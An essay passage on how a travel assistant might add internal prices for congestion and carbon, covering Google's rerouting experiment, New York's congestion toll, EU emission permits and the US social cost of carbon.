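In each city, the researchers used past traffic data to pick roughly 100 road segments that had recurring bottlenecks or were very busy at peak times. They then added a penalty to those segments in the routing algorithm. When a trip would have passed through one of them, the modified algorithm favoured an alternative with a similar travel time on a similar type of road. The experiment ran for six months and changed the recommended route for under 2% of the trips that Google observed.

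The researchers switched whole cities between the old and new algorithms from day to day, a method known as a switchback design, rather than randomly assigning individual trips to one or the other. The two-road example shows why. When a fifth of drivers follow the price, their trips take 60 minutes and everybody else's take 48, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 50.4. Most of the benefit goes to drivers who don't follow the price, so comparing the two groups on the same day would make the price seem to lengthen trips by 12 minutes. Comparing days when the price is on with days when it is off captures the whole effect.

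Some evidence for the method comes from internet traffic, which also suffers from congestion. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) used simultaneous experiments on paired network links as a benchmark for simpler designs. An emulated switchback gave accurate estimates and no false positives, while a before-and-after comparison produced false positives for most of the quantities measured.

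On the targeted segments, driving speeds rose by around 2% and fuel consumption rates fell by between 0.5% and 1%, based on median estimates averaged across the cities. Across all the segments that the change affected, including the roads that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by around 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. This wider measure matters more, because a penalty could easily speed up 100 bottlenecks by slowing down everything around them. In Atlanta, the diverted traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which took only a small increase.

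Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes further figures from the news site SFGate. Travel times fell by 0.7%. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways. Speeds in those areas rose by about 4.6%.

A 0.7% saving is about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip, which no driver would notice. But if a million people each saved 13 seconds on each of 250 working days a year, they would save about 900,000 hours, worth $18 million at $20 an hour. The experiment is therefore evidence that harms too small for anyone to perceive can be worth reducing.

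The climate benefit is much smaller. Arora and Kreidieh estimate potential savings of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, while SFGate reports about 1,000 tonnes a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles. At $100 a tonne, even 5,000 tonnes would be worth only $500,000, so the case for this kind of rerouting depends mainly on time savings.

### How the penalty differed from a marginal-cost toll

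Google's penalty was a congestion price only in a loose sense. A marginal-cost toll applies to every road, including the one a driver takes to avoid the bottleneck. Google penalized only selected segments, so its algorithm did not account for the delay that a diverted car causes on its new route. The speeds on all affected segments suggest that this delay was small in the experiment, but it would grow if the app diverted more cars.

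The penalty also applied to road segments chosen from past traffic, whereas a true marginal-cost toll varies with current traffic. Arora and Kreidieh don't give the penalty's size or derive it from an estimate of the delay that one more car causes. The results show that penalising busy roads can help, but not whether Google's penalty was above or below the marginal external cost, so a larger or smaller one might have worked better.

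The biggest difference from a marginal-cost toll is that Google's algorithm in effect capped the time each user could lose. It considered only alternatives with similar travel times, and within that limit it did what it could for everyone else. A marginal-cost toll sets no limit on the length of a detour, as long as other people save more time than the user loses.

In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) examine how much total travel time could fall if drivers accepted routes slightly slower than the fastest one available. They report that even a small cap on the extra time can allow a large benefit. In their example, a trip has ten stages, each with its own bridge and ring road. Selfish drivers take all ten bridges and need ten hours. If each driver instead takes the ring road in one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing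 so at each stage, every trip lasts 9.1 hours. A driver who took all ten bridges would then need 9 hours, so each driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest, but every trip is 9% shorter than before.

That example is close to the best possible case. Cheng and Jiang prove that with linear delays and a tolerance of 1%, total travel time can fall by at most about 10%. On a single bridge and ring road, the same tolerance reduces it by only about 1%. They also show that on general networks the tolerance can do as much harm as good. Drivers who accept slightly slower routes may spread out in ways that increase total travel time, so the benefit depends on the app choosing the right detours.

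For an assistant, a cap is more practical than a full price because users are less likely to leave over a detour of a few seconds than over one of ten minutes. But a cap ignores the size of the harm. If a five-minute detour would save other people an hour, an assistant with a one-minute cap would not recommend it, although one using a full price would.

The published results leave out several things needed for a full accounting. Arora and Kreidieh do not report how much time, if any, the diverted drivers lost, separately from what everybody else gained. They measured speed, travel time and fuel, but not noise or danger to pedestrians on the roads that received extra traffic, though the preference for similar types of road probably kept many cars off small streets. It is also unclear whether anybody outside Google knew about the diversions while they were happening. The company declined to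 tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers.

### What navigation apps do without a price

Drivers still had Google Maps on the days without the penalty, so the experiment compared navigation with the penalty to ordinary navigation. The benefit of the penalty therefore depends partly on how ordinary navigation affects traffic.

Google Maps helps the people who use it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City during the Covid-19 pandemic. Users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Those the app rerouted saved 12.5% and 3.4%. These savings are much larger than the 0.7% from the ten-city experiment, but they include only the benefit to users.

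The effects on a whole city are more mixed. In the simulations of four navigation services mentioned at the start, every service concentrated traffic, congestion and emissions on fewer roads in all three cities. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, reports that the emissions saved by each further increase in adoption follow a non-linear curve, with a threshold that varies by city and service. The same patterns emerged in settings simpler than a real city, so they are unlikely to be specific to the three street plans.

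*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a transportation network* (2024) also finds that more navigation is not always better. In its simulations, traffic flowed best when 30% to 60% of drivers followed routes that the app updated as conditions changed. The researchers also modelled congestion as an infection spreading from road to road, and found that its rate of spread was lowest relative to its rate of clearing when 40% of drivers followed such routes.

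These are simulations, and the best share of drivers would differ from city to city. But they fit the two-road model, in which advice that is sensible for each driver puts everybody on the same bridge. They also suggest that a congestion price is most useful for the largest providers, whose recommendations are most likely to fill a road. Some of the improvement in Google's experiment may have come from spreading out traffic that navigation apps had concentrated, but a comparison between two versions of Google Maps can't show how much.

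It is also uncertain whether the gains would grow if Google diverted far more than 2% of trips. Alexandre Bayen, one of the study's authors, told SFGate that the researchers deliberately "only operated at the margin". If rerouting made driving noticeably faster, more people would drive and the roads would fill up again, which transport researchers call induced demand. Switching between algorithms from day to day is a poor way to detect this, because few people would change their commute for a benefit that comes and goes. A toll limits induced demand by deterring some trips, which an internal price does not do.

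## New York's $9 toll: avoiding a second charge for the same harm

On most roads, drivers pay nothing for the delay they cause, so an assistant can count all of it. Many drivers in Manhattan already pay a congestion toll, so an assistant that also subtracts the full harm of their trips counts part of that harm twice.

### What the toll did to traffic

Since January 5, 2025, New York has charged cars $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. At other times the charge is $2.25. Trucks pay more, and two highways along the edge of the zone are exempt. The car toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the toll was still in force in November 2026 and that the federal government, which had tried to end it in court, offered other cities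 $100 million that month for traffic schemes that could include similar tolls.

*The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates the toll's effect from Google Maps data. Traffic in most American cities sped up that winter, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The paper instead uses generalized synthetic control, which measures how New York's traffic moved with traffic in Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore before the toll, then uses those cities to predict what New York's speeds would have been without it.

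In the January 2026 revision of the study, speeds inside the zone were 11% higher than predicted. Speeds outside it also rose, especially on roads leading to the zone. Drivers avoiding the toll could instead have crowded the surrounding roads, and in a survey before the launch, most economists were unsure whether traffic just outside the zone would increase.

How much speeds rose depended on how close each road was to gridlock. In the first version of Cook and colleagues' study, traffic density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge.

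If drivers value their time at $40 an hour, they gained at least $14.3 million a week after subtracting the toll, not counting any benefit from the revenue. *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, a set of draft slides from 2025, splits the daily effect on private cars between trips that pay the toll and trips that don't.

| | Trips that pay | Trips that don't |
|---|---|---|
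| Number a day | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Total time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Average saving per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Net gain to drivers | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

Drivers who paid nothing received almost 90% of the time savings, at 12 seconds per trip. Drivers who paid the toll were worse off on average. In the revised study, a car driver heading into the zone comes out ahead only if they value their time at more than $153 an hour.

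Other estimates of the effect inside the zone are lower. In its *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, reports that speeds rose 4.6%. Taxi and ride-hailing records in the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026) show a rise of only 1% for trips entirely within the zone. Both figures compare 2025 with 2024. The policy analyst Charles Komanoff points out in *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* (2026) that speeds in the zone had been falling by 5% a year, so even holding steady was an improvement. That decline explains only part of the gap.

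*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) also finds signs that drivers switched to untolled crossings. But its main estimate, a 40% fall in traffic in the zone, is far above the MTA's figure of an 11% fall in vehicle entries. The study compares the zone with the rest of Manhattan, which is a poor benchmark if the toll changed traffic there too.

If Cook and colleagues are right about the spillovers, an assistant that prices only the delay inside the zone will set its price too low. A car bound for Manhattan also delays people in Queens and New Jersey who never enter the zone.

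### The rule for double counting

Suppose a trip is worth *V* to the driver before the toll, the toll is *t*, and the harm to others is *D*. The driver loses *t* and the city gains *t*, so the toll cancels out of the total. The trip is worth making if *V* is greater than *D*.

The driver's own benefit is *V* − *t*, and the assistant subtracts an internal price *p* from it. For the score to equal the total gain,

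*V* − *t* − *p* = *V* − *D*

which gives

*p* = *D* − *t*

Suppose a trip is worth $20 to the driver, the toll is $9 and the harm to others is $15. The internal price is the $6 of harm that the toll doesn't cover, so the score is 20 − 9 − 6 = $5. The trip should go ahead, because the driver gains $11, the city gains $9 and everyone else loses $15. An assistant that subtracted both the toll and the full harm would get −$4 and block the trip. With the same toll and harm, it would wrongly block every trip worth between $15 and $24.

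The assistant can reach the same score by ignoring the toll and subtracting the whole harm, since 20 − 15 is also 5. Either way, it has to know how much of a quoted price is a toll or tax. It still subtracts the full cost of fuel, because that money pays for something the trip uses up.

A harm of $15 is realistic for Manhattan. Komanoff estimates that each minute of driving in the zone delays other vehicles by a combined two minutes. At the federal value of time for local personal trips, $21.80 an hour, that delay is 73 cents of harm per minute of driving, or about $15 for 20 minutes. The $9 toll covers the harm from only about the first 12 minutes.

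### Which payments to subtract

The payment to subtract is the extra amount that this particular choice will cost the user. Cars pay New York's toll once a day, so a second trip into the zone on the same day costs nothing more. Taxi and ride-hailing passengers pay a small charge per trip instead. Including an older surcharge from 2019, it comes to $3.25 for a taxi and $4.25 for an Uber or Lyft. If each trip does $15 of harm, the internal prices are very different:

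| Trip at peak time | Extra public charge | Internal price |
|---|---|---|
| Private car, first entry of the day | $9.00 | $6.00 |
| Private car, second entry | $0 | $15.00 |
| Taxi | $3.25 | $11.75 |
| Uber or Lyft | $4.25 | $10.75 |

Without an internal price, an assistant would favour a taxi over the user's own car partly because the taxi's charge is lower, even though the taxi takes up just as much road. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) consider this difference in charges a major shortcoming of the scheme, because private cars are a minority of the zone's traffic. In slides for the Transportation Research Board, Komanoff attributes nearly half of the vehicle miles in the zone to taxis and ride-hailing cars.

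Komanoff wants the city to replace the flat charges on taxis and ride-hail cars with a charge for each minute in the zone. In his model, per-minute charges that raised the same revenue would increase the toll scheme's overall speed gain from 4.3% to 6.4%. One obstacle to extending such charges to private cars is that drivers don't want the city to track them. A navigation assistant already has the planned route, so it could price each minute without sending the route to anyone.

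### A toll designed to raise money

New York did not set its toll by estimating the harm. The 2019 law, published by the New York State Senate, aimed to reduce traffic and required the toll to raise enough, after costs, to fund $15 billion of transit projects. Governor Kathy Hochul later postponed the launch and cut the planned charge from $15 to $9, based on what voters would accept.

The rule still works because it depends on what the user pays, not why. If the harm is $15, the correct internal price would have been zero under the planned $15 toll and is $6 under the actual $9 toll. It should fall to $3 when the toll rises to $12, and to zero when the toll reaches $15. A provider that fixed the internal price at $6 today would be overcharging by 2028.

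The provider can't work out *D* from a revenue target, so it needs a separate estimate, and estimates vary. Streetsblog NYC (2023) reported that Komanoff and a co-author put the full cost of a driver's congestion, emissions and noise at three times the $15 toll they proposed. If the harm is $45, the internal price would be $36 after subtracting the $9 toll, and the $20 trip should not go ahead. Estimates can also easily leave out some harms. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that ambulances travelled 5–6% faster after the toll began, a benefit that cost-benefit studies of congestion pricing usually omit.

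A democratic objection to filling the gap is that Hochul lowered the toll so more people could afford to drive into Manhattan, and an assistant that adds an internal price of $6 would discourage some of those trips. The best reply is that the cut set how much money the state would take from drivers, and the assistant takes none. But this will not persuade a user who wanted to drive, which is a good reason to let users see the internal price.

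### When the toll is higher than the harm

Late in the evening, a car may do only $1 of harm while its driver still pays the $9 toll. The rule then sets an internal price of 1 − 9 = −$8, which is a subsidy. A trip worth $5 to the user scores 5 − 9 + 8 = $4, so the assistant recommends it. This is correct in total, since the city gains $9 while the user loses $4 and everyone else loses $1. But the user pays $9 for a trip worth $5, and the city doesn't compensate them.

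An assistant that works for the user should not do this. The simplest fix is to set the internal price to zero whenever the toll exceeds the harm. Some worthwhile trips will not happen as a result, but the city can correct that by lowering the toll at quiet times, as it already does overnight.

A similar problem can arise even when the harm is greater than the toll. Drivers have learned to wait for the cheaper rate that starts at 9 p.m., when the MTA's data show a jump in entries. Suppose a car does $15 of harm whether it enters at 8:55 or at 9:00. The internal price is $6 at 8:55 and $12.75 at 9:00, so the total cost is the same and the assistant has no reason to wait. The user then pays $6.75 more to arrive five minutes earlier. To prevent this, the assistant can discard any option if another one does no more harm and leaves the user better off. It would then wait until 9:00, unless five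 minutes were worth more than $6.75 to the user.

### One tax for several harms

A fuel tax is harder to handle than a toll because it is a single payment for several harms. Suppose a drive causes $2 of damage through climate change, $1 through local air pollution and $4 through congestion, and the driver pays $3 in fuel tax. The total harm is $7, so the internal price should be $4.

The correct method is to add up the harms and then subtract the $3 tax once. If an assistant instead subtracted the tax from each harm separately and set negative results to zero, it would deduct the same $3 three times, charging nothing for the climate, nothing for air pollution and $1 for congestion.

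This is difficult if the assistant prices only carbon. If it subtracted the whole $3 tax from the $2 of climate damage, the carbon price would be zero, even though the driver has not paid for the other $5 of harm. Those other harms exceed the tax, so none of the tax is left to cover carbon, and the assistant should charge the full $2. On an empty country road, the other harms come to $1. The remaining $2 of tax covers the climate damage exactly, so the carbon price should be zero.

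Whether a government calls its tax a carbon tax or a road tax doesn't change these sums. The name is only a clue to which harms the government had in mind.

### Flights under an emissions cap

The rule changes when a government limits the total harm. Airlines need a permit from the EU's emissions trading system for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit on flights within Europe. Power stations and heavy industry draw on the same supply of permits, which shrinks each year.

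Suppose an assistant persuades enough travellers to take an electric train that an airline burns less fuel and emits one tonne less carbon dioxide. The airline needs one permit fewer, and a steelworks can buy that permit and emit the tonne instead. If the total number of permits is fixed, the switch has no effect on total emissions. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

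When total emissions are fixed, the internal carbon price should be zero, even if a tonne does far more damage than a permit costs. One more tonne from a flight forces another emitter to cut a tonne. That cut costs about as much as a permit, because firms reduce emissions whenever that is cheaper than buying a permit. The traveller has already paid this cost through the fare, assuming the airline passes it on.

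In practice, the EU's total number of permits is not completely fixed. Officials count the unused permits in circulation each year. Under rules adopted in 2023, if the count exceeds 1,096 million, the EU withholds 24% of that number from future auctions and puts those permits in a reserve. It then cancels any permits in the reserve above 400 million. An avoided tonne leaves one more permit unused, so the EU adds 0.24 of a permit to the reserve in the first year and 24% of the remaining 0.76 in the second. After three years it has added 56% of a permit, and it cancels all of that if the reserve is already above 400 million.

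The share can also be much higher or lower. When between 833 million and 1,096 million permits are unused, the reserve takes everything above 833 million, so each extra unused permit adds one permit to the reserve. Below 833 million, the reserve takes nothing, and the waterbed effect is complete again.

Let λ be the share of an avoided tonne that stays avoided, *D* the damage from a tonne and *P* the permit price. One more tonne from a flight adds λ tonnes to total emissions and makes other emitters cut 1 − λ tonnes, at a cost of about *P* per tonne. The cost to others is λ*D* + (1 − λ)*P*, and the traveller has paid *P*. The internal price is the difference:

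*p* = λ × (*D* − *P*)

This rule is the same as the toll's when λ is 1, and it sets the internal price at zero when λ is 0. Suppose the damage is $200 a tonne, a permit costs $80, and λ is 0.56, meaning that 56% of an avoided tonne stays avoided. The internal price is then about $67 a tonne. For a flight that emits 150 kilograms more than the train, the charge is about $10, compared with $30 if the assistant ignored the permits and charged the full damage.

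Estimating λ is harder than this arithmetic suggests. An assistant that steers people away from flights for many years reduces future demand for permits. Traders who expect this will pay less for permits now, so factories will emit more now and leave fewer unused permits for the reserve to take. If most of the reduction comes after the reserve has stopped taking permits, total emissions could rise. But cheaper permits may make it politically easier to tighten the cap later, which would make λ larger. The EU has also revised the reserve's rules more than once, so a provider would need to re-estimate λ when they change.

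The formula applies only to what the cap covers. Flights also warm the climate through condensation trails and nitrogen oxides. Airlines need no permits for these effects, so an assistant should price them in full. Most flights from Europe to other continents are also outside the cap.

The cap can also reverse a comparison between two ways of travelling. Suppose a flight emits 150 kilograms per passenger, and driving the same distance emits 100 kilograms. Petrol for cars is not under the same cap. If the cap is fixed, driving instead of flying frees permits for 150 kilograms of emissions elsewhere and adds 100 kilograms from the car, so total emissions rise by 100 kilograms. An assistant that charged both options the full damage per tonne would recommend the car.

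## The US estimate of $190 a tonne: building a carbon price under deep uncertainty

A damage-based carbon price has to come from models, because carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries and each tonne does too little damage to observe. Published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and a provider can't check them within weeks, as it can check a congestion price against real traffic.

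The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 causes $190 of damage worldwide, in 2020 dollars. This is one of the most thoroughly documented figures, and the method remains instructive, although a January 2025 executive order directed the agency to consider dropping such figures from federal decisions.

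### From one tonne to a stream of damage

EPA runs a chain of models twice, once for the world as expected and once with a small extra pulse of carbon dioxide. The difference between the two runs gives the extra damage per tonne in every later year. The agency repeats this 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, then averages the results.

The estimate starts with projections of population, income and emissions up to the year 2300. A larger population means more people can be harmed, and richer people will pay more to avoid harm. The population projections extend a statistical method used by the United Nations. Ten demographers reviewed them and thought the range for future fertility was too narrow, so the modellers lowered its bottom end from 1.66 children per woman to 1.20. On average, population peaks at about 11.2 billion and falls below 10 billion by 2300. Income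 per person grows by about 1.6% a year for most of this century and by 1.1% after 2200. Another ten experts estimated future emissions, taking into account the climate policies they expected.

Nobody can confidently forecast the year 2300, but the far future has a limited effect on the estimate. After discounting, the yearly damage from a tonne peaks before 2100 in every version of the model.

EPA next converts emissions into warming using FaIR, a simple climate model that approximates much larger simulations and is fast enough to run thousands of times. Its most important uncertain input is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. The median value is 2.95°C, and 90% of the values lie between about 2°C and 5°C. EPA uses two other models to estimate sea level rise. The average rise by 2300 is 2 metres in the first and 4 metres in the second, a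 difference mainly due to the rapid collapse of ice cliffs, which only the second includes.

To turn warming into money, EPA averages three damage models. One uses local data for nearly 25,000 regions, one works country by country, and one summarises 20 earlier studies. The first two break the damage down by type. These are their figures for a tonne emitted in 2030, at EPA's central discount rate:

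| Type of damage | Regional model | Country model |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Labour productivity | $47 | Not included |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total, as published | $233 | $219 |

The country and regional models' totals are within 7% of each other, and the summary of earlier studies gives a similar $238. But the country model's figure for agriculture is about 25 times the regional model's, so the totals agree partly by coincidence, and their agreement is weaker evidence for the price than it seems.

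Most of the health damage comes from deaths in hot weather, minus the deaths that milder winters prevent. EPA values preventing one death in the United States at about $10 million and scales this figure by average income for other countries, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts as about $1 million. Equity weights could correct this bias towards richer people, as they could for travel time.

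Any damage the models leave out counts as zero. The omissions include most effects of changing rainfall, extreme weather, ocean acidification, conflict and the loss of species. EPA concludes that its figures are probably too low. It cites an estimate by Simon Dietz and colleagues that eight climate tipping points, such as thawing permafrost and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, would together raise the expected damage by about 25%.

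### Discounting

Much of the damage will fall on people who are not yet born, so the price depends heavily on how much their losses count today. EPA uses a rule that comes from the work of the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

*r* = ρ + η × *g*

Here *r* is the discount rate, so damage of *D* dollars in *t* years counts as *D* × e^(−*rt*) dollars now. The first term, ρ, is pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. In the second term, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

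EPA chose ρ and η to match interest rates. Ten-year US government bonds returned an average of between 1.5% and 2% a year after inflation from 1991 to 2020, and between 2.1% and 2.8% from 1973 to 2020. The agency therefore used three near-term discount rates. In the table, the fourth column assumes steady growth of 1.6% a year, and the last two columns give EPA's prices per tonne in 2020 dollars.

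| Near-term rate | ρ | η | Value now of $100 of damage in 100 years | Price, emitted in 2020 | Price, emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $7 | $120 | $140 |
| 2.0% | 0.20% | 1.24 | $11 | $190 | $230 |
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $19 | $340 | $380 |

With the central values and 1.6% growth, *r* is 0.20 + 1.24 × 1.6, or about 2.2%. Pure time preference contributes only 0.20 percentage points of this, and the rest comes from the assumption that future people will be richer.

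But growth is uncertain, which raises the price. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.6% or 2.6% a year. With EPA's central values, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $39 today if growth is slow and $3 if it is fast. The average is $21, almost twice the $11 for steady growth of 1.6%. The slow-growth case raises the average because a dollar of damage matters more in a poorer future. An opposing effect is that a richer world has more to lose and so may suffer more damage in dollars. EPA captures both effects by discounting each of its 10,000 runs at a rate based on that run's own growth.

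### How far the estimates spread

EPA's three prices cover only a small part of the range of published estimates. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The median was $39 a tonne, but a few very high estimates raised the mean to $132.

They also surveyed the people who wrote those studies. Of 176 authors, 68 replied and 48 gave complete answers. On average, these 48 put the literature's typical figure at $60 and the best estimate at $142. They attributed most of the gap to effects that models often leave out, such as lasting damage to economic growth and the difficulty of replacing nature with other goods.

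Moore and colleagues then used machine learning to reweight the published estimates towards the discount rates and model features that experts prefer. The resulting distribution has a median of $185 and a mean of $283, with 90% of values between $32 and $874. The median is close to EPA's central figure, but the upper tail is longer. The probability of a value above $350 is 27%, compared with 17% in EPA's distribution.

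The survey supports a high price less strongly than it first appears to. Respondents underestimated the literature's mean, which is $132, and their own best estimate was only slightly higher than that, at $142. The reweighted mean of $283 is twice what they proposed. That figure could still be right, since people may judge individual model features better than a final number, but it depends on the reweighting method. A different method, based on regression, gave a mean of $633.

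Bilal and Känzig (2026) estimate a much higher price, more than $1,200 a tonne, in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*. Earlier studies usually compared countries that had unusually warm years with countries that did not, which leaves out any harm that a warmer planet does to all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead measure how world output changes after natural swings in the global average temperature, including the oceans. They find that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output per person by more than 20%, whereas earlier work implied 1% to 3%. When they use local temperatures in the same model, the price falls to $149, so the higher figure comes from the choice of temperature data.

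They attribute about half of the effect to extreme heat, drought, wind and rain, which follow global temperature more closely than local. Ocean temperature accounts for most of the effect on output. This suggests that models built on local air temperatures may miss much of the damage, as well as harms to the ocean itself, such as acidification.

One weakness is that the data since 1960 contain just 60 yearly observations of global average temperature. A few warm years that happened to precede recessions could produce a large false effect. Bilal and Känzig therefore control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and repeat the analysis with data back to 1860. The results are similar, and no single year drives them. But the 95% confidence interval for the price runs from $399 to $2,015.

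A harder objection is that natural temperature swings are small and temporary, while climate change is large, lasting and predictable. People may adapt to a permanent change in ways they would not adapt to a single warm year. Bilal and Känzig's model lets businesses adjust their investment, but they acknowledge that it captures adaptation imperfectly. Their estimate also implies that the world would be more than 20% richer today without the warming since 1960. They argue that nobody noticed the loss because it built up slowly and was masked by ordinary economic fluctuations.

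The figure also changed as the paper developed. Lazarus (2024) gives it as $1,056 in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, a set of slides on the June 2024 draft. By November 2024, Bilal and Känzig had raised it to $1,367. The EDHEC Climate Institute places their damage estimates at the upper end of the current range. The paper gives an assistant's provider a serious reason to put some weight on very high prices, but it doesn't replace all the other evidence.

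Newer work is also revising details of the conventional approach. Many projections add the average annual warming to every day of the year, although summers and winters are warming at different rates. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) found that accounting for the seasons increases projected mid-century damage to growth by about 16%. This correction is small compared with the gap between $190 and $1,200.

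### Facts and values

Some of this spread would shrink with better evidence about how sensitive the climate is, how crops respond to heat and whether a hot year does lasting damage to an economy. The spread also depends on how much a death in 2150 should count today, which is an ethical question rather than a factual one.

Moore and colleagues estimated how much each choice contributes to the variation between published figures. Discounting accounts for 25% of the variation their analysis explains, η for 4%, and the weights given to rich and poor people for 3%. These three choices are largely about values, and together they account for about a third of the explained variation. Most of the rest comes from the structure of the models, including 13% from whether climate change slows economic growth in the model.

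American policy shows how much the value choices can matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that EPA used figures of $1 to $8 a tonne in a 2019 rule. The models and assumptions were otherwise similar to those behind the previous administration's much higher estimates, but the agency counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

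The later increase came from both new models and changes in discounting. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the government's 2021 figure was $89 at a discount rate of 2.5%. EPA's 2023 figure was $140 at a near-term rate of 2.5% and $230 at 2%. The rise from $89 to $140 came mostly from the new models, though EPA's new discounting method contributed too. The rise from $140 to $230 came entirely from the lower rate.

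Basing the discount rate on bond returns still involves a value judgment. Supporters say that these returns show how people actually trade the present against the future, and that money invested today could compensate future victims. But nobody has promised to pay that compensation, and no bond market extends centuries ahead. People who buy bonds are also mostly planning for their own lives, so their choices are weak evidence of what they owe to strangers born in 2150.

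The alternative is to choose ρ and η on ethical grounds. Ramsey thought any pure time preference between generations was indefensible, since a person's date of birth doesn't change how much their suffering matters. A tiny rate may still be reasonable because humanity might not survive. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year for this reason, implying about a 91% chance of surviving a century. Critics reply that if ρ is close to zero and η is around 1, people today ought to save an implausibly large share of their income. EPA cites a survey of economists in which the most common answer for ρ was zero and the median was 0.5%. The median for the overall discount rate was 2%.

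### The break-even price of a flight

An assistant often doesn't need to settle these disputes. Suppose a flight is worth $40 more to the user than a train, after counting both the fares and the user's time, and emits 150 kilograms more carbon dioxide. No tax or permit covers the emissions. The break-even price is the benefit divided by the extra emissions:

$40 / 0.15 tonnes = $267 a tonne

The flight wins below this price and loses above it.

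| Price per tonne | Source | Charge for 150 kg | Flight's score relative to the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | EPA, 2.5% rate | $18.00 | +$22.00 |
| $185 | Moore and colleagues, median | $27.75 | +$12.25 |
| $190 | EPA, 2.0% rate | $28.50 | +$11.50 |
| $283 | Moore and colleagues, mean | $42.45 | −$2.45 |
| $340 | EPA, 1.5% rate | $51.00 | −$11.00 |
| $1,200 | Bilal and Känzig | $180.00 | −$140.00 |

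EPA's figures for 2030 lead to the same choices, with the flight winning at $230 and losing at $380.

For the same 150 kilograms, a flight worth $60 more than the train would be the better choice at all three of EPA's 2020 prices, and a flight worth $15 more would be the worse choice at all three. Uncertainty about the price matters only when the flight's extra benefit is between $18 and $51. With the wider 90% range from Moore and colleagues, it matters when the benefit is between about $5 and $131.

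The break-even price can also show what kind of disagreement the choice depends on. At a 2% discount rate, EPA's three damage models give prices of $190, $190 and $200 for a tonne emitted in 2020, so all three favour the flight. At 1.5%, they give $310, $330 and $370, so all three favour the train. Within EPA's estimates, the choice therefore depends only on the discount rate, switching from the train to the flight as the rate rises past roughly 1.7%.

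### Rules for acting on a wide range

The standard approach is to use the expected price, calculated by multiplying each possible price by its probability and adding the results. One trip barely changes the climate, so its expected harm is the expected price times the extra emissions. With the $283 mean from Moore and colleagues, the assistant would book the train, even though the flight is more likely than not to be the right choice under their distribution, because the losses are larger when the flight is the wrong choice.

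The main weakness of this rule is that the average depends on the extreme estimates, which have the least evidence behind them. Moore and colleagues removed the top and bottom 0.1% of their distribution before calculating the mean. Their tests suggest that the published estimates have infinite variance, in which case a few new studies could change the average a lot.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that catastrophic risks could make the expected damage unlimited. Suppose climate change might halve world income once, twice, three times, and so on, with each extra halving half as likely as the last. If η is 1.24, each halving makes a lost dollar matter about 2.4 times as much. Each extra halving therefore adds about 1.2 times as much expected harm as the last, so the total has no limit. If each extra halving were only a quarter as likely as the last, it would add about 0.6 times as much,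 and the total would be finite. Economists call the first distribution fat-tailed because the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

An assistant that applied an unlimited price literally would reject the flight whatever its benefit, and then reject the train in favour of staying at home. Any usable version of the argument has to limit how bad a catastrophe can be, and the price then depends on that limit, for which there is little evidence. The argument gives governments a strong reason to insure against disaster by cutting total emissions, but it is much less useful for choosing between a plane ticket and a train ticket.

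A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. For emissions, this means using the highest price in the range. At $874 a tonne, the flight comes out $91 worse than the train, so the assistant would book the train. The result depends on which estimates are considered plausible. If the range includes the top of Bilal and Känzig's confidence interval, $2,015, the assistant would give up a $300 benefit to avoid 150 kilograms of emissions, however unlikely that price is.

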